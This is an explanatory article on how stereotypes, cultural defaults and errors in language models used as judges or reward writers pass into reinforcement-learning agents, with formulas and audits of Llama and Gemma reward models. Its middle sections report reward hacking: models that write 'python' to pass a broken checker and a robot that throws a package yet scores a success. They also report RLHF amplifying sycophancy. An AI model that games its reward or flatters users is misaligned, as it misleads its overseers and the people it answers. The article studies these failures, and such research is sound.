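# How Biases in Language Models Pass to the Agents They Reward

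## How a language model comes to reward an agent

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers long wrote the rule for calculating this reward by hand. Since about 2023, many have given that job to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or to a vision-language model, which works with both images and text. These models learn from huge collections of human writing and pictures, and they absorb stereotypes, local customs and mistakes from them. An agent rewarded by such a model might act on those biases even if it has never processed any text.

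The practice is now common in research. For robots alone, the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026) classifies 114 methods of producing rewards with large pretrained models and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 annotated videos of real robots. These methods come from the research literature, so the count does not measure how many working robots learned this way.

### Reward and policy

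Suppose a household robot is holding a dirty plate. Its cameras give it observations, and it chooses actions such as rolling forward, pulling a door or letting go. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is usually a neural network. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the plate ends up in the dishwasher and 0 at every other moment. At first it moves more or less at random. Whenever a sequence of actions earns a 1, the training algorithm makes those actions slightly more likely. After thousands of attempts, mostly in simulation, the robot learns to load the dishwasher. If it were rewarded for putting the plate in the sink instead, the same robot would learn to do that.

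Timing counts too. In the standard formulation, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the policy should maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at the tenth step is worth about 0.91 and the same reward at the hundredth step about 0.37, so a robot that dawdles earns less.

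A robot moving at random may never earn a reward that arrives only at the end of a task. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for gripping the plate, approaching the dishwasher or keeping the plate level. Each addition is another guess about what good behaviour looks like, and the guesses are often wrong. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a poll of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. A language model is attractive here because its training data already contain a rough account of what people do with plates.

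### Five routes from a model to a reward

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, replaced the hand-written rule with a question to GPT-3. Their prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (a few examples or a phrase), a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether that behaviour met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, and training went on as usual. In one experiment the agent bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls, and had to learn a style such as stubbornness. The prompt conveyed the style only through three sample negotiations, each with a yes or a no and a short explanation. A bias could enter wherever the examples don't settle the model's answer. It could also enter earlier, when software turns the agent's behaviour into text, because whatever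 the text omits cannot affect the score. Researchers now call a language model a judge when it is prompted to score or compare outputs without being retrained for the purpose.

Other methods use the language model before the agent acts. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had a model suggest goals from a text description of the agent's situation, then rewarded the agent when a caption of its latest action was close in meaning to a suggestion. Bias is most likely to enter this method through the list of goals, since the agent earns no reward for an activity that is never on the list.

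It is often easier to pick the better of two things than to put a number on either. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, accordingly gave a language model pairs of captions describing events in the video game NetHack, and trained a small network to reproduce its choices. Such a network is a reward model. It assigns every event a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices through the formula

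P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Two events with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an event that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. So if the language model's labels favour one of two equally good events 73% of the time for some irrelevant reason, the reward model learns a one-point gap between them, and an agent can earn the extra point by bringing about the favoured event. The language model isn't used after the labelling, so the reward model must also score events that no comparison covered, and a bias in the labels can spread to those scores.

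Language models can also write the reward as a computer program. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and GPT-4 returned 16 candidate programs. The system trained policies on the candidates, evaluated them with the task's own metric (for many tasks, success or failure), and sent the best program back to GPT-4 for revision, along with statistics on how each part of the reward had behaved. Each task had five runs of five rounds, for up to 400 candidates. On 29 simulated tasks, the winning programs beat rewards written by human experts 83% of the time. In one program from the paper, for turning an object in a robot hand, GPT-4 chose a weight of 0.5 for rotation and 0.3 for the distance between fingers and object, and subtracted 0.2 times a penalty on fast spinning.

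*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write reward programs from a compact description of the environment, and these matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The paper's examples show how a bias could enter. An instruction to open a cabinet leaves open whether the robot should pull the handle or the edge of the door, and an instruction to make a four-legged simulated robot lie down leaves open which way up it should be. The language model either chooses an answer when it writes the reward program or leaves the matter to chance. A user who watched a video of the four-legged robot asked for the other orientation, and the next version of the code produced it. This remedy depends on the user noticing the problem, which is easier with an upside-down robot than with a slight tendency to serve some members of a family before others.

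Su, Sun and Yu (2026) describe a social version of this problem in their position paper, *The End of Reward Engineering*. The instruction "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and they expect that different language models may turn the same words into quite different rewards, though they don't test this. They also count the models' grasp of social norms among the main advantages of the approach. That seems right, but a cultural bias would be passed on through the same knowledge.

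A task score like Eureka's filters out only the mistakes that lower it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with the newer GPT-5 and found that a humanoid robot threw a package to a target when it was supposed to push it there gently. The package arrived, so the run counted as a success. Their own system adds a vision-language model that evaluates videos of the trained robot and guides changes to the reward code. This corrects the throwing, but it also gives a model's judgement of proper behaviour a second way to affect the reward.

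Finally, a model can score pictures. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, which turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, and based the reward on how closely the lists point in the same direction. With the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the goal, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel. It mastered five of eight poses, put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. In a standard exercise, a car learned to climb a hill only after the researchers added realistic textures to the simulator's plain graphics. Other visual details could plausibly shift the score too. If most captioned photographs of people washing dishes show women, a scene with a woman at the sink may match "washing the dishes" better than the same scene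 with a man. In the tests in *RoboReward* (January 2026), vision-language models scored robot tasks far less well than images or text.

### Reward models for chatbots

The most familiar use of reward models is in chatbots. A chatbot is an agent only in the formal sense that its action is the next piece of text. Naseem (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which people rank or compare answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each answer, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. The formula is generally the one from the NetHack example. Human labels are expensive, so developers also automate the labelling. *Sailing AI by the Stars* (2025) lists language models that critique their own outputs, strong models that serve as judges, and fixed rules for accuracy and format.

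A bias could come from the people or systems that supplied the comparisons. It could also come from the base model, the pretrained language model that developers usually convert into the reward model, because the base model already has associations before it processes any comparisons.

More recently, developers have had judges mark answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions with no checkable answer. Taste and custom can influence the marks most on these questions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) varied the judge while keeping the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge still meaningfully affected the trained policy.

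### Stereotypes, cultural defaults and commonsense errors

"Bias" covers several things that researchers have to measure in different ways. One is the stereotype, a fixed association between a social group and a trait, role or treatment. Suppose the household robot is holding out a dishcloth. A judge that scores "the robot hands the cloth to the mother" above "the robot hands the cloth to the father" would teach the robot to hand dishcloths to women. The natural test is to swap the group, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. The fact that women do more of the housework in many countries would not justify the higher score, because it does not determine who in this kitchen should get the cloth.

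A cultural default is a norm or practice of some societies that a model treats as normal everywhere. For example, a model might reward an agent for setting every place at a table with a knife and fork, which suits some households but is wrong for a family that eats with chopsticks or by hand.

A commonsense error is a wrong belief about how objects, places or rules ordinarily work in the agent's environment. For example, a language model would be making one if it rewarded an agent for putting a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, where the pan could rust.

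Kwon and colleagues also used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The researchers trained agents to respond on behalf of users with different ideas of an acceptable share. One user refuses anything below 30%, another anything below 60%, and a third anything except an even split. If the offer is 40%, the first user's agent should accept and the other two should refuse. A language model with a single built-in notion of a fair offer would therefore train some of these agents well and others badly, and no further fact about the money would show which notion was correct.

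The same paper reports that GPT-3 got the definition of Rawlsian fairness, the principle of making the worst-off player's reward as large as possible, only partly right. A reader can check that definition against a textbook, but not whether an agent ought to follow Rawlsian fairness or maximise the players' total winnings. Measuring a cultural default therefore requires first choosing a point of comparison, such as survey answers from one country, the wishes of one household or the spread across several populations. Two auditors who choose different points of comparison can judge the same reward differently without either making a mistake.

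### Three links in the evidence

To show that an agent has inherited a bias, a researcher has to show that the language model is biased, that the reward it produces is biased, and that the bias in the reward changes how the trained agent behaves. None of these guarantees the next. A model may have strong stereotypes about nurses and still write an unbiased reward program for spinning a pen, because nothing in that program refers to people.

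How a reward will affect an agent's behaviour is less predictable than it seems. The table gives the average accuracy that Kwon and colleagues measured for the language model's reward labels, for agents trained on those labels, and for agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward labels | Agents trained on them | Agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
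| Two-player matrix games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Bargaining over objects | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has to find only one good outcome, so it can do well even if the reward mislabels others. In the bargaining task, the agents were less accurate than their labels, but most of that gap remained when they were trained on the true reward, which suggests that the task itself was hard. Errors passed from labels to agents most clearly in the Ultimatum Game. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a single example without its explanation, label accuracy fell by about 32% on average and agent accuracy by about 29%. None of this involved a social bias, and the Ultimatum Game lasts only one step, so the figures show that errors in a reward can pass to the agent almost in full, but not that they usually do.

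Recent surveys make the same distinction. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a reward may improve a policy without accurately tracking progress on the task, and that an accurate measure of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates evidence that a reward rises and falls with real progress from evidence that a policy trained to maximise it does what the designer wanted. Good scores on a fixed set of recordings don't show that the trained policy will do what the designer wanted, because training changes which situations the agent encounters and steers it towards whatever the reward overvalues.

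Most studies cover one or two of the three links. Audits usually compare scores without training any agents, while papers that train agents tend to report success rates and seldom look for bias. To cover all three links, researchers would need to find a bias in the model, find it again in the reward, and then train two sets of agents that differ only in whether their reward contains the bias.

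## When a biased reward changes what is learned

Suppose a judge scores the household robot half a point higher for handing the dishcloth to the mother than to the father, although either would do. After training, the robot might hand the cloth to the mother no more often than before, slightly more often, or almost every time. The result depends on both the score difference and how training turns scores into behaviour, and a good part of the answer follows from fairly simple mathematics.

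### From a small gap to a strong habit

Developers who train a chatbot by reinforcement learning start from a base model that already writes well, and they don't want training to ruin its writing. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy produces. Here π(y) is the probability of an output under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the base model. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

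average reward − (1/β) × penalty

A large β means a weak penalty. (Some papers attach β to the penalty itself, so that their β is the inverse of this one.) Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution in this form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

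*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one output to another cannot improve the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same everywhere. For an output y it is worth

r(y) − (1/β) × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]

Setting this equal for two outputs a and b, and rearranging, gives

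π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

If a and b are equally good but the reward for a is higher by d, training multiplies the odds of choosing a over b by exp(βd). Suppose a robot initially chooses each half the time, and d = 0.5. With β = 1, the odds become 1.65 to 1, so the robot chooses a about 62% of the time. With β = 10, they become 148 to 1, or about 99%. The table shows the result for other starting points.

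| Share of a before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these values of β is unusual. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran experiments at all three in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. But only the product of β and d matters. A developer who doubles every reward and halves β gets the same policy, so we can't tell whether a half-point bias is large without knowing the strength of the penalty.

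A reward model also learns a gap of half a point when the language model labelling its data prefers a to b 62% of the time. With β = 1 and a neutral starting policy, the robot reproduces that 62%. With β = 10, it amplifies this slight preference and chooses a almost every time.

When an agent takes many steps, small differences in reward can add up to the same gap. Rolling towards the mother's end of the table might earn an extra 0.05 at each of the next ten steps, so that one early choice would add half a point to the total reward, ignoring discounting.

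A robot can hand over a cloth in many ways, so a real bias usually concerns a group of outputs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extended the formula to groups to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse false beliefs that users express. Under weak training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong training, the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can make agreement more common even if the average agreeing answer scores worse. An audit that compares only averages could therefore get the direction of the change wrong. The size of the shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agreeing answers before training, so weak training has little effect on a base model that almost always or almost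 never agrees.

They then tested the prediction against behaviour. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Next they had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreeing replies scored higher and fell where correcting replies did. This selection involved no training, but a version of the chatbot trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users more than its predecessor did. The experiment didn't test stereotypes, but the same algebra applies to any trait that divides outputs into two groups.

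### Bias that the reward did not cause

A trained agent can be biased even when its reward is fair. The base policy π₀ remains a factor in the formula, so if two outputs earn the same reward, their original odds don't change. A robot that began by handing the cloth to the mother 90% of the time will keep doing so. Even a reward biased in the opposite direction may not reverse the original bias. If the reward model prefers the father 70% to 30%, then at β = 1 the odds for the mother are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, and she still gets the cloth 79% of the time.

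Xiao and colleagues prove that this happens even if the reward model represents human preferences exactly, and that other penalties of the same family don't prevent it. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority preference virtually disappears from the trained model because the base model gave it a probability close to zero. To check how common such starting points are, they generated pairs of answers with two open language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base models very often gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, because a long answer's probability is a product of many factors and is therefore tiny compared with a short answer's. Much of the imbalance may therefore be unrelated to opinions or social groups.

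The researchers also tried a different penalty, which encourages varied answers as long as the base model gives them a reasonable probability. With this penalty at β = 1, a measure of the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The base model's influence therefore shrank, but a good deal of mismatch remained.

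Dropping the penalty creates the opposite problem. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two answers that people prefer 51% to 49%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.04. A policy that maximises only reward gives the majority's answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only counteracts this. Actual training can narrow behaviour further than the formula predicts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the penalty is weak, a network that cannot represent the ideal mixture of outputs tends to concentrate on a few successful ones because they are easy to learn.

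Training can also amplify a preference between choices that earn the same reward, so an agent that becomes more biased during training has not necessarily learned the bias from its reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed a popular training method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the paper's mathematical model, which leaves out the penalty, the good answer that was most probable at the start eventually replaces all the others. A robot that begins by handing the cloth to the mother 55% of the time could thus end up doing so nearly 100% of the time, even though both choices earn the same reward. The mathematical model simplifies real training considerably.

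### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

In the formula so far, the language model's score is the whole reward. But designers often add the score to a task reward they trust, to speed up learning. An added reward can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

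Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that is safe. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns something, and moving back costs about as much. This is potential-based shaping, and it provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

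To see why, let the robot hold a clean dish, starting from a state with potential 0. A language model gives a potential of 0.8 to a dish in the drawer and 0.2 to a dish on the counter. The discount factor is 0.9. One step after the robot puts the dish down, the household gives a final reward R, the task ends and the potential returns to 0. The discounted totals are

drawer: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (R − 0.8) = 0.72 + 0.9R − 0.72 = 0.9R

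counter: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (R − 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.9R − 0.18 = 0.9R

The robot gets more reward at first by choosing the drawer, but loses all of the extra one step later. The language model's bias about where dishes belong therefore cancels out, leaving only the household's R.

Now suppose the designer adds Φ itself to the robot's reward when it puts the dish down. The drawer is worth 0.8 + 0.9R and the counter 0.2 + 0.9R, where R is the final reward for that location. The robot will prefer the counter only if the counter's final reward exceeds the drawer's by more than 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If a household prefers its dishes on the counter by less than that, the robot will still put them in the drawer. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

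Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply this to language models. They use one prompt to have the model split a task into subgoals, and another to have it rate from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. That rating serves as the potential. They conclude from the theorem that the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing which policies are best. They warn that Text2Reward and Eureka, whose language models write general reward programs, have no such protection, so a bad program can change what the agent ultimately learns to do. They advise engineers to use the potential form or justify doing without it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses instead.

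The 2026 paper offers limited evidence for its claim. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the theorem by calculation on a toy problem with three states, using four different potentials, one of which had values 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward. The best policy stayed the same each time. They also trained agents in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, but they switched the shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The grid-world results therefore don't test shaping. Agents with the language model's subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and ordinary agents in 28.1%, but this difference means little because there were only three runs of each and far too little training.

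The formula also has a flaw. It compares the new state with the old state under the same subgoal, so the terms cancel, as they do for the dish, only while the subgoal stays fixed. When the agent moves on to the next subgoal, the potential for the finished subgoal may be close to 1 and the potential for the new one close to 0. The difference remains in the total as a real bonus for finishing a subgoal that the language model chose. Scoring the next state under the next subgoal would restore the cancellation. The bonus matters because the model's choice of subgoals can also be biased. In a separate check on 20 grid-world tasks, the model's plans covered 54.8% of the correct subgoals on average and contained about five unnecessary ones.

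Even a correct potential can still affect the policy an agent ends up with, because the theorem concerns the best policy and real training stops before reaching it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent initial estimates of how valuable each state is. The language model's scores therefore act as initial estimates, which the agent gradually corrects through experience. If training is short, or the agent seldom tries the alternatives, some of the scores' influence will remain when training ends.

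The theorem's guarantee is particularly weak when two choices are equally good, which is true of many choices that stereotypes concern. If the mother and the father are equally good recipients of the cloth, always picking the mother and always picking the father are both optimal policies. The theorem guarantees that both remain optimal, but it does not determine which one the agent will learn. An agent whose initial estimates favour the mother may try her first, receive full reward, and never have a reason to change.

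Finally, shaping requires a trusted reward to preserve. With R = 0 in the dish example, both totals are zero, and the robot has no reason to choose one behavior over another. A designer who has only the language model's judgments must therefore use them directly as the reward, as Kwon and colleagues did with GPT-3's yes-or-no answers. Any bias in those judgments is then part of the goal.

### Withheld reward and mistaken reward

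A language model can fail to reward something good, which is called a false negative, or reward something bad, which is called a false positive. Their consequences differ because training changes how often the agent encounters each error. False negatives become less frequent as the agent shifts from a good action that earns nothing to another that is rewarded, while false positives become more frequent because the agent repeats a bad action that earns a reward.

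In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that they had deliberately broken. One version rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark, and after a delay did about as well as models trained with a correct checker. Another version accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the models learned to write something that looked like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number. According to figures for this experiment in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off higher, at 64.3%, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum.

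The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. A mistaken reward that the models seldom triggered at first could still ruin training once they found it. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, also conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study they cite, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of its questions reversed still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without errors, though another model collapsed at 30%. Rad and colleagues explain the general pattern by the share of good outputs that earn a reward minus the share of bad outputs that do. In their model, random errors affect only the speed of learning as long as this difference is positive, but training makes the policy worse if it is negative.

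Game agents show the same asymmetry. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games, using vision-language models to score how well the agents followed written instructions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, it received rewards for falling off cliffs. To compare missing rewards with undeserved ones, the researchers built an artificial reward that was correct except for the errors they put in. Removing some of the deserved rewards hurt the agents less than adding small undeserved ones, worth 0.1 each, at scattered places on the map. The researchers acknowledge that their games, which involve long sequences of steps with few real rewards, may exaggerate the effect.

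Newer models make the same mistake. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that a vision-language model tended to reward simulated robots before they had finished the task. In *VLAW* (2026), a model that judged whether a robot had succeeded, yes or no, gave too many false positives. Accepting a yes only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8 reduced them.

Withheld rewards do little harm to the task score as long as the agent has another way to succeed. It has no other way if, for example, the activity it should learn is missing from a language model's list of goals. Even when the score doesn't suffer, withheld rewards can change how the agent does the task. Egashira and colleagues' models recovered their accuracy by permanently giving up a correct formatting mark. Suppose a judge rewards 95% of handovers to the mother and 85% of handovers to the father, though all of them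 are fine. The average gap is 0.1. With β = 10, a robot that started at 50/50 will choose the mother 73% of the time, and without a penalty the best policy for collecting reward always chooses her. The cloth gets delivered either way, so the success rate doesn't show the change.

The effects of mistaken rewards don't always carry over to new tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write programs, using a public set of tests known to pass some wrong programs. Training on these tests raised the reward by 8.37 points more than the programs deserved, but on new tasks the models were only 0.20 points behind models trained on much stricter tests. Before training, the models already produced the same wrong programs, and the share of undeserved rewards did not grow during 400 training steps. Most of these errors were specific to one task, so there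 was no general trick to learn. A stereotype is probably closer to the "python" case, because "give it to the mother" is a simple rule that can be applied in every kitchen.

### What an inheritance test needs

A fair reward can preserve or even magnify a bias the agent already had, so comparing an agent with its earlier self is not enough to show the effect of a biased reward. The comparison also needs a second agent, trained in the same way on a reward without the bias. Zhang's experiment is a good model, although it studied programming errors. Two sets of agents started from the same language model and trained on the same 250 tasks for the same number of steps, with the same five random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training). Only the tests that determined the reward differed. Zhang scored both sets on new tasks with the same strict tests, sampled the untrained model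 for comparison, and registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

In the dishcloth example, the researcher would first count how often the untrained robot chooses the mother when both parents are equally close and free. One group of robots then trains on the judge's ordinary scores. The other trains on the average of two scores, one for the actual scene and one for the same scene with mother and father swapped, so that handing the cloth to either parent gets the same score. This removes the gap between mother and father but keeps the judge's other tendencies. Using a different judge for the second group would change many things at once. Zhang's comparison has this problem to a small degree, because the two sets of tests shared no tests for most tasks.

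After training, the researcher counts handovers again in scenes that neither group has encountered. The count must come from the robots' behaviour, not the judge's scores, because those scores contain the bias under investigation. Suppose the untrained robot chose the mother 55% of the time, and after training the robots with the fair reward choose her 65% of the time and those with the biased reward 90%. The rate for the biased-reward group has then risen by 35 points, of which 25 come from the bias in the reward and 10 from training itself.

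Experiments need enough runs to distinguish an effect from chance. In Hounwanou and colleagues' grid world, the ordinary agent had only three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate ran from 4.8% to 65.2%, wide enough to hide an effect of 25 points. Failure to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too small, so a finding of no inheritance requires a limit below which a gap counts as negligible. Zhang set this limit at 1.5 points in advance, and could then show that the true gap was very probably below 0.75.

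The researcher can also vary β. By the formula, the same half-point gap should move the robots much further at β = 10 than at β = 1. If they move by the same amount at both settings, something other than the gap is probably moving them.

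## Audits of reward models for values, stereotypes and dialect

Auditing a finished reward model by scoring selected texts is much cheaper than training two groups of agents to compare their behaviour. Such an audit covers only the reward, but it can be very thorough because a reward model can score any text, including answers that no chatbot would write.

### Scoring every possible word

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or bits of code. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000, few enough to test every one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They tested ten reward models, nearly all from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking based on how often a reward model scores the better of two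 answers higher. For each model, they supplied every token in turn as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the tokens by score.

Two of the ten models came from one developer, who used the same preference data for both but built one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The top token was "LOVE" for the Gemma version and "freedom" for the Llama version. Across all ten models, the base model, considered alone, accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely the rankings agreed. But much of this overlapped with the models' positions on RewardBench, and when the researchers analysed both factors together, the base model had only a small separate effect.

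Christian and colleagues tested the contrast more systematically in 2026, in the study that also gives the exponential formula from the previous section. They used the same ten reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma, but replaced the single question with 54. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half covers every combination of three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" or "in the world", and three ways of requesting a one-word answer.

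They also replaced their own reading of the top tokens with word lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others. The published dictionary gives many entries only as stems. The researchers completed these by hand because an automatic search for words beginning with "win" would also have found "winter" and "wing". This produced 963 words, but the main test used only the nouns.

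For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, was 0.40 to 0.43. At 0.4, if both groups follow a bell curve, a value drawn at random from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal.

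The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models looks larger at the top of the ranking. On average, the ten highest tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones, since their top ten still included more communion words than agency words.

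A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On the "best" questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The Llama-based models still ranked authority words relatively high, which is hard to explain as approval of authority. Some words may get higher scores whatever the question. The 2025 study had already found, for example, that common words tended to outscore rare ones. In eight of the ten models, this held even for answers to "the worst thing ever", after a correction for how positive or negative each word is.

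### A difference that predates the reward

The researchers traced the contrast back to the base models. They calculated how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small models not yet trained as reward models, were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the lists. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the raw pretrained versions, so the difference must have arisen at least in part during pretraining.

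They then used the exponential formula backwards, to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama:

β × r(y) = log π₂(y) − log π₁(y) + constant

Here π₁ is Gemma's probability for an answer and π₂ is Llama's. The result, an implicit reward, describes the difference between the two models in the same units as an ordinary reward, even though Llama is not a fine-tuned version of Gemma.

In its raw form the implicit reward is dominated by junk. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" with probability 0.4 and Llama with probability 0.1. The difference in logarithms is −1.4. For a stray code fragment with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion, the difference is −6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

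½ × (π₁(y) + π₂(y)) × (log π₂(y) − log π₁(y))

"Love" now gets about −0.35 and the code fragment almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten chosen words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. All ten words appeared at the top of the list.

For the small Gemma and Llama models on the "greatest thing ever" question, the measure ranked "Freedom" first among some 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is strong evidence that the two families differ, but weaker evidence about language models in general, because every pair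 compares a Gemma model with a Llama model.

### How much preference data it takes

Reward models from different developers differ in many ways besides their base model. To isolate the base model's effect, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, saving a copy every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies, as scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma version while scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama version. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap persisted.

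The table adds the other runs, including an exploratory one with Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | over 630,000 | Still large |

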